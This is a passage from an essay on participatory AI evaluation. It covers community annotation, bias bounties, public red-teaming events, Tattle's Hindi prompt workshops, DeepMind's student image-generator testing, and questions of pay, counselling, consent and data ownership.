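Much of the case against GPT-3.5 rests on errors, such as inventing content or reversing meanings, and that part would not apply to a better model that avoided them. Felkner and colleagues also argue that, however accurate the model, using it to process what community members say can defeat the purpose of asking them, which is to ground the benchmark in their experience. They conclude that annotators with lived experience are "absolutely essential".

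The case against replacing community annotators with a language model is strongest when the model has to decide what counts as harm. Its judgments of what is offensive come from its training, and the benchmark is meant to find faults in that training. If the model doesn't classify a remark as an insult, it may leave the remark out of the test and later repeat it to users, and the test won't detect the problem. A more capable model may miss the same insults if it was trained on similar text. The community also hasn't given the model authority to decide what counts as harm, as it might give a person it chose and could replace.

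But extraction doesn't have to involve that decision. The respondents have already said in their own words what hurt them, and the extractor only has to shorten this without changing the meaning. A model that does this faithfully no more replaces the community's judgment than a good transcriber does. Human annotators aren't the community either, since a few researchers who share an identity with 295 respondents may still differ from them in age, class or politics. Goyal and colleagues' ratings show how often people disagree about the same comment.

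Refusing to use models also burdens members of the group, who are left to do the work themselves. Smith and colleagues point out that expecting disabled people to keep correcting other people's language is an unfair division of labour, even when they are paid. Their finding that disabled readers accepted GPT-4o's annotations suggests that some communities would be glad to hand over part of the work. It does not show that they would hand over all of it, because approving a model's explanation of a story gives the model less authority than letting it decide what the group finds harmful.

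Community members can themselves decide what to delegate. They could let a model read the 1,180 accounts, then audit a sample and edit the resulting list of 182 phrases, removing any they do not recognise and adding any that are missing. They would still read insults about themselves, but only for about an hour and without the stories of who said them and what happened next.

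## Reports from participatory evaluations: pay, consent and control

In a participatory evaluation, the people an AI system affects help choose the tests, run them or judge the results. Community members who decide which tasks to give a language model already do this on a small scale. Larger evaluations involve other parties, such as a company that supplies the model or a government agency that organises the evaluation. Someone then has to decide who gets paid, who may use the results and what happens when a participant wants to stop.

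### Queer in AI's workshop on bias bounties

In a bias bounty, a company invites the public to find biased behaviour in its system and scores the reports by its own rules, often awarding prizes. Twitter held one in 2021 for the software that cropped its users' images. Some members of Queer in AI took part and were disappointed that the scoring missed harms common among queer people. They later held a workshop on how such contests should work, as Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023) recount in *Bound by the Bounty*.

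The workshop had two three-hour sessions at a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, one online and one in person. Nine teams of about three to five volunteers took part. The organisers were all LGBTQIA+ but did not record how many of the participants were. Nobody tested a system for a developer, so there was no finding for a company to act on. The workshop is useful because it gathered opinions of the arrangement from the kind of people evaluators want to recruit.

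Six of the nine teams raised risks to participants. Someone who reports a harm she experienced may reveal her sexuality to strangers. One team described an "exposure harm", because people have to encounter biased behaviour before they can report it. Another asked, "Are bug bounties exploitative?"

The organisers did not seek approval from an ethics board, since they would have needed it from every country, university and company they represented. Instead, the conference's session chairs reviewed the proposal, and participants learned about the risks beforehand and chose on a form whether the organisers could analyse their work. That seems adequate for a three-hour discussion, but it would be weak protection for people who spend months reading abuse.

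Dennler and colleagues conclude that communities should own bounties. One team said, "we don't want random tech companies to have ownership of this", and suggested that local youth centres could look after the data while companies supplied only the tools. The researchers counted only two teams that discussed ownership directly. Both met online, where teams were asked to criticise existing bounties, so the other teams may not have discussed ownership simply because they were working on something else. All the participants were attending an academic conference, and people without institutional backing might have given payment a higher priority.

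### Public red-teaming events

Other organisers have opened testing to far more people. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, 2,244 people tested language models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the testing, ran three more events in late 2024. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for the organisers, describe these later events in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*.

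The first event, run online with the US standards agency NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers then tested four developers' products in person, at an event that Humane Intelligence organised with an unnamed US government partner. One of the 30 calls the in-person event "quite exhilarating" in Williams College's *Red Teaming 2* and was pleased to meet people from government and industry. Those are real rewards, but the enthusiasm may not carry over to testing for abuse, because film spoilers don't hurt anyone's community.

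The third event came closer to community annotation. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited people from nine Asian countries to test models for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. More than 50 participants tested Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that they found over 1,000 prompts that elicited such stereotypes, and that more than 300 people joined an online round that December.

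Participants in Singapore had some say in the design. At workshops beforehand, they helped to name the three main bias concerns in each country, and they later gave feedback on the organisers' analysis of answers in regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. But the organisers had invited them as experts in culture, language and AI. Japan's six, for example, came from two universities, a national research centre, the country's AI safety institute and a deep-learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). Although they came from the country concerned, they did not necessarily belong to the groups that the stereotypes were about.

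Kennedy and colleagues do not mention pay or psychological support for any of the three events. Many experts could presumably attend during paid working hours, but a volunteer from a small community group could not.

They report that the Singapore event produced data for building new benchmarks and that the government is following up the problems it revealed, but they don't report a change to any of the models. IMDA held another challenge in 2026, with over 80 participants from 14 countries, but IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) says the focus had moved to leaks of private data. The 2026 challenge therefore did not retest the biases that people had found in 2024.

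### Tattle's Hindi workshops

Tattle, one of the organisations behind Uli, has gone furthest in treating contributors as experts. In 2024, the engineering consortium MLCommons funded it to write 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and about sex-related crimes, to test whether language models respond safely. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed the project for *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, and Chandhiramowuli also helped with the project itself.

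Tattle recruited 23 people, including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists. Many belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them. They met online for six 90-minute workshops, no more than one a week, and wrote prompts in small groups. Tattle opened the shared documents only during the workshops, which limited each person's time with the material to nine hours. It also arranged access to trauma-informed counselling for everyone.

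Tattle paid participants 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. Fewer people came than it had budgeted for, so it shared out the remaining money at the end, which added 932 rupees for each workshop a person attended. Someone who attended all six earned 16,392 rupees, or about $184. If all 23 participants had done so, their pay would have totaled about $4,240, or $2.12 per planned prompt. Tattle came to understand that MLCommons would be unlikely to fund a larger dataset made this way because it would seem too expensive.

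The contributors chose sex-related crimes as the second subject and argued for widening it to sexual violence. They were much less interested in deciding what happened to the finished datasets. Most interviewees thought Tattle should decide the licensing and leaned towards letting social media platforms have the data, even for free. One called this unfair but added that it "is the reality that we've always lived in". Only one contributor pressed for more control over the licence. For some of the others, who faced physical violence in their work, online abuse was not the most urgent problem.

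Community ownership of a dataset creates more work for people who may already be short of time, because governing it involves meetings, legal questions and negotiations with companies. A project could pay a few willing contributors to do this work on behalf of the others. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues still think collective governance is worth pursuing, because including people's knowledge in a dataset does not give them any power over the platforms that harmed them.

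### Students testing image generators

Google DeepMind worked on a much larger scale. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) contracted with two universities in India, one in Ghana and one in Nigeria. Students at these universities looked for prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. At least 524 people contributed a total of 26,139 pairs of prompts and images. University staff supervised the students and checked their submissions.

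The company paid each university an average of $120 to $150 per student and supervisor for a 12-week task. The universities decided how to distribute the money. The two in India gave each student a fixed amount with a weekly quota, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid per prompt and added incentives such as certificates or internet data. Students could drop out at any time.

Each prompt returned 12 images. The 120 students in Punjab submitted 5,286 different prompts, an average of 44 each, so the average student saw at least 529 images, not counting failed attempts. The researchers budgeted for a counsellor in only one of the four places, Punjab, where about 39% of the students (around 47) used the service. Students elsewhere received practical tips and a list of outside resources.

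This is one of the few figures on how many people seek help during such work when help is easy to get. Rastogi and colleagues measured no symptoms, so it does not show that 39% were ill, and some students may have gone out of curiosity or to talk about their exams. But an organiser who expects only one or two people to want counselling should probably budget for more. The students in Karnataka worked under a similar arrangement without a counsellor, and a short questionnaire in both places would have shown whether a counsellor made a difference.

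The students had considerable freedom over what to test, but they classified harms on a submission form from an earlier online challenge, which offered fixed types. They used its "other" option for things such as a monitor lizard inside an Indian house, which is a bad omen, or a person waving with the left hand, which is impolite in parts of Ghana. The researchers also sent supervisors examples of prompts to encourage and discourage.

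Afterwards they published the prompts and labels but required an access check for the images, to limit misuse. Some of the image generators were Google's own, so the company was in a good position to fix what the students found. Rastogi and colleagues do not say whether it did, and they leave open how developers should respond to something like a bad omen.

### Samiksha: paid individuals and unpaid organisations

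Samiksha, an Indian evaluation from 2025, divided the money differently. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes how it tested chatbots' answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Microsoft Research India ran it with Karya, which provides paid digital work to people with few opportunities, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI.

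Five health organisations advised, without pay, on which topics mattered and what a good answer would look like. The researchers kept the interviews short because the organisations had little time, and they plan to find a way to pay them in future. Fifteen data workers then wrote or adapted about 100 questions each at 10 rupees per question, or about 1,000 rupees ($11) per worker. Judging the chatbots' answers paid 20 rupees per task. Workers could skip topics, including reproductive health.

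At 10 rupees a question, a worker would have to write one every 30 seconds to match Tattle's basic hourly rate. Many questions ran to several sentences about family pressure, old injuries or conflicting advice, so nobody could have kept up that pace. Coordinators also sent some questions back for revision, and workers earn nothing extra for revisions under a flat rate per question.

Writing about diabetes or breastfeeding is less distressing than writing hate speech, so the lower pay doesn't prove that Samiksha treated people worse. It does show how much pay for lived experience can differ between two evaluations in the same country. Hamna and colleagues report no resulting change to the three models they tested. However, *UPDESH* (2025), a project that creates training data for Indian languages, repeated their method in 11 languages and used the resulting 4,399 questions to compare versions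 of language models.

### Is unpaid participation exploitation?

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) make the best-known case against unpaid participation. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people in and gains approval or useful work while keeping all the decisions to itself. They point out that much of machine learning already depends on people who never agreed to help, such as the photographers whose pictures ended up in training data. They want developers to treat participation as work, which means asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering them compensation.

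Their argument is about power as well as money. Paying for an afternoon's consultation would not satisfy them if the company then ignored the advice. They also doubt genuine partnership is possible in a business that wants to sell one product everywhere at little extra cost. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt about red teaming: "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?"

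Pierre and colleagues, in *Getting Ourselves Together* (2021), describe an "epistemic burden" that wages don't cover, which falls on communities that researchers repeatedly ask to document and prove the harm done to them. Meta's Trusted Partner programme, in which expert organisations report dangers facing users of its platforms, may be an example. In a review cited by Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, some of the partners said the scheme was under-resourced and left them with the work and risk of reporting, with no commitment from Meta to act.

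Volunteers can reply that they are not working for the company. Dennler and colleagues propose treating bounties as mutual aid, in which people look after one another and are motivated by the benefit to their community. Most of Tattle's contributors cared more about the project's purpose than about the money. One, a lecturer with a doctorate, thought the payment was "like a gift or a prize".

The same lecturer recognised that this was easier to say on a good salary. Another person, who had contributed to Tattle's earlier work, declined to join the Hindi project because the pay was too low. A project that relies on goodwill will tend to hear from people who can afford to work for little or no pay. Google's open online contest for finding faults in image generators had no African participants in its first round, according to Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*. Later university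 partnerships brought in 264 people from Ghana and Nigeria, though training and local supervisors probably helped as well as money.

Volunteers also have reason to fear that whoever pays will take control. DeepMind's research team told the students' supervisors which kinds of prompt it wanted fewer of, and a less scrupulous company could do the same to discourage embarrassing prompts. Refusing payment would not have solved this. At Humane Intelligence's in-person event, developers applied to have their products tested and the organisers took the risk categories from an existing list, so even unpaid participants would have had no say in which products or risks were covered. A better safeguard is a contract that lets participants publish their results without the payer's approval, with the money held by a third party.

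Payment may also make it harder for participants to stop, and it can count as income under rules for means-tested benefits. A disabled tester who accepts $150 could lose part of a benefit or face a reassessment whose time and worry far outweigh the payment. None of the evaluations described above reports asking people about this. Letting participants get advice and then choose, for instance between full payment, expenses only and payment to an organisation, is a better response to the problem than paying nobody.

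The burden of giving evidence is harder to remove. Developers can fairly say that they need new tests, because both models and insults change and a complaint about last year's model may no longer apply. But a benchmark is meant to let researchers test again without going back to the community. A developer that wants fresh testimony could first say what it did about the previous findings and commit to answering the new ones. Kennedy and colleagues describe no such commitment from the companies whose models people tested.

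### Payment by item, by hour or by stipend

Suppose an annotator agrees to label 1,600 posts, which the organisers expect to take 45 seconds each, or 20 hours. They could pay 18.75 cents a post, $15 an hour or a fixed stipend of $300. If all goes to plan, the three come to the same amount:

| What happens | Per post | Per hour | Fixed stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finishes in 20 hours | $300 | $300 | $300 |
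| She finishes in 40 hours because the posts upset her | $300, or $7.50 an hour | $600 | $300, or $7.50 an hour |
| She stops after 400 posts and 5 hours | $75 | $75 | $300 |

Annotators paid by the hour can work slowly without losing income, and a stipend lets them stop when they need to. Payment by the post offers neither protection, because it rewards speed, which is bad for difficult judgements, and annotators lose money whenever they take a break. Tattle nevertheless paid by the post for Uli, to avoid limiting how long people took. This is a real advantage for someone with children or irregular shifts, as long as they don't depend on the income.

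Paying per item also fails to reward work that does not directly produce items. Some of Tattle's contributors were uncomfortable with shared online documents, so they talked about hate crimes and stereotypes they knew of while others turned the discussion into prompts. They were paid by the hour and earned the same as everyone else, but would have earned little or nothing at a rate per prompt.

The weakness of hourly pay is that longer sessions earn more, which gives a person short of money a reason to keep reading. Tattle dealt with this by limiting the workshops, and that limit, rather than the form of payment, kept exposure down.

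A stipend works as the table shows only if the organisers pay it in full to people who stop early, as Kim and colleagues promised the Korean testers. A weekly quota, as in the Indian half of the DeepMind project, makes a stipend more like payment by the item with a deadline. A student who is a few prompts short of the quota has a strong reason to continue if her payment depends on it. Organisers who pay in full regardless risk people taking the money and doing very little. A small community project can reduce that risk by recruiting people it knows and paying in instalments, say $75 at the start of each quarter of the work.

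The DeepMind figures don't show which form of pay leads to more exposure, because the places differed in too many other ways. Students in Ghana, whose university paid by the prompt, submitted an average of 61 different prompts each. The average was 26 in Nigeria, where pay was also by the prompt, and 44 in Punjab, where pay was fixed. Nobody has randomly assigned annotators to different forms of pay and measured their distress.

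Prizes are the riskiest form of payment for this kind of work. A contest that rewards the most successful attacks pays most to those who have seen the most harmful output, and it may pay nothing to people who spent hours looking and found little. Humane Intelligence (2025) offered a $6,000 prize pool for an accessibility contest that asked people to build tools. If 100 people had each spent ten hours looking for abuse instead, the same pool would have averaged $6 an hour, and most of them would have received nothing.

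For upsetting material, the best arrangement is probably an hourly rate with a weekly limit and a guaranteed minimum for anyone who stops. Payment should also cover later check-ins. Kim and colleagues note that distress may not appear until after a session, and they want organisations to remain responsible for long-term follow-up. A half-hour conversation a month later would cost $7.50 per person at $15 an hour, plus pay for whoever leads it.

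### New testimony or old

Evaluators can often use what a community has already said instead of asking people to relive their experiences, and this takes much less time. Beuk and Spanakis needed at most nine ratings for each WinoQueer stereotype they adapted for Dutch, or at most 1,539 in all. At 15 seconds each, that is under six and a half hours of reading, with no accounts of assaults. The ratings were still necessary because some phrases did not fit and others were missing.

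Samiksha shows how reusing existing questions can fail. Two of the health organisations shared real questions from their chatbots, with the users' informed consent, and data workers adapted 260 of them into each language. The researchers then left them all out of the evaluation because many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone, and others mentioned medicines or government schemes that were not relevant in another region. The adaptation cost only about 7,800 rupees ($88) at the stated rate, but the workers' effort was wasted.

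Hamna and colleagues still intend to reuse such logs. They noticed that questions written for the project tended to be less urgent than those real patients ask. In fairness work, existing testimony has the same advantage over testimony collected for a study, because people wrote it for their own reasons rather than to fill a researcher's categories.

Testimony also goes out of date, as lists of slurs do. A member of one of the Queer in AI teams warned that "using old data won't represent you accurately", since people's identities and the words they use for them change. The comment was about platforms that hold personal data, but it applies equally to a survey answer from someone who has since come out, moved country or stopped using a label. A benchmark should therefore date each item, and the community should check the list every year or two.

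Someone who described an assault to help a university test for bias did not necessarily consent to a company training a model on her words. *SAFARI* (2026), a collection of stereotypes from sub-Saharan Africa, limits its use to evaluating and improving models. Honest users will then know what the contributors expected, but the restriction can't stop anyone else once the file is public. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues point to licences that communities have written for their own language data, such as the Kaitiakitanga and Esethu licences, which are meant to keep control with the community and make outsiders give something back.

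The right to withdraw conflicts with anonymity. *AfriStereo* (2025), which draws on surveys in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, released only combined results so that nobody could identify a respondent. This is sensible, but a project that keeps no link between people and their answers can't later remove one person's contribution or ask her about a new use. *SAFARI* instead thanked its moderators, coordinators and linguists by name. Naming suits people who want credit for skilled work, as Uli's co-authors did, but it would endanger a gay respondent in a country that punishes homosexuality.

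A trusted community organisation could address this by keeping contact details separate from the answers, linked by a code that the researchers cannot trace. It could pass on requests and remove an answer when its author asks. At the start, respondents would give separate permission for the current benchmark, later research and commercial use, and say whether they want to be contacted again. The consent form should also state that answers cannot be removed from copies others have already downloaded. The organisation would need funding to answer messages for as long as people used the data.
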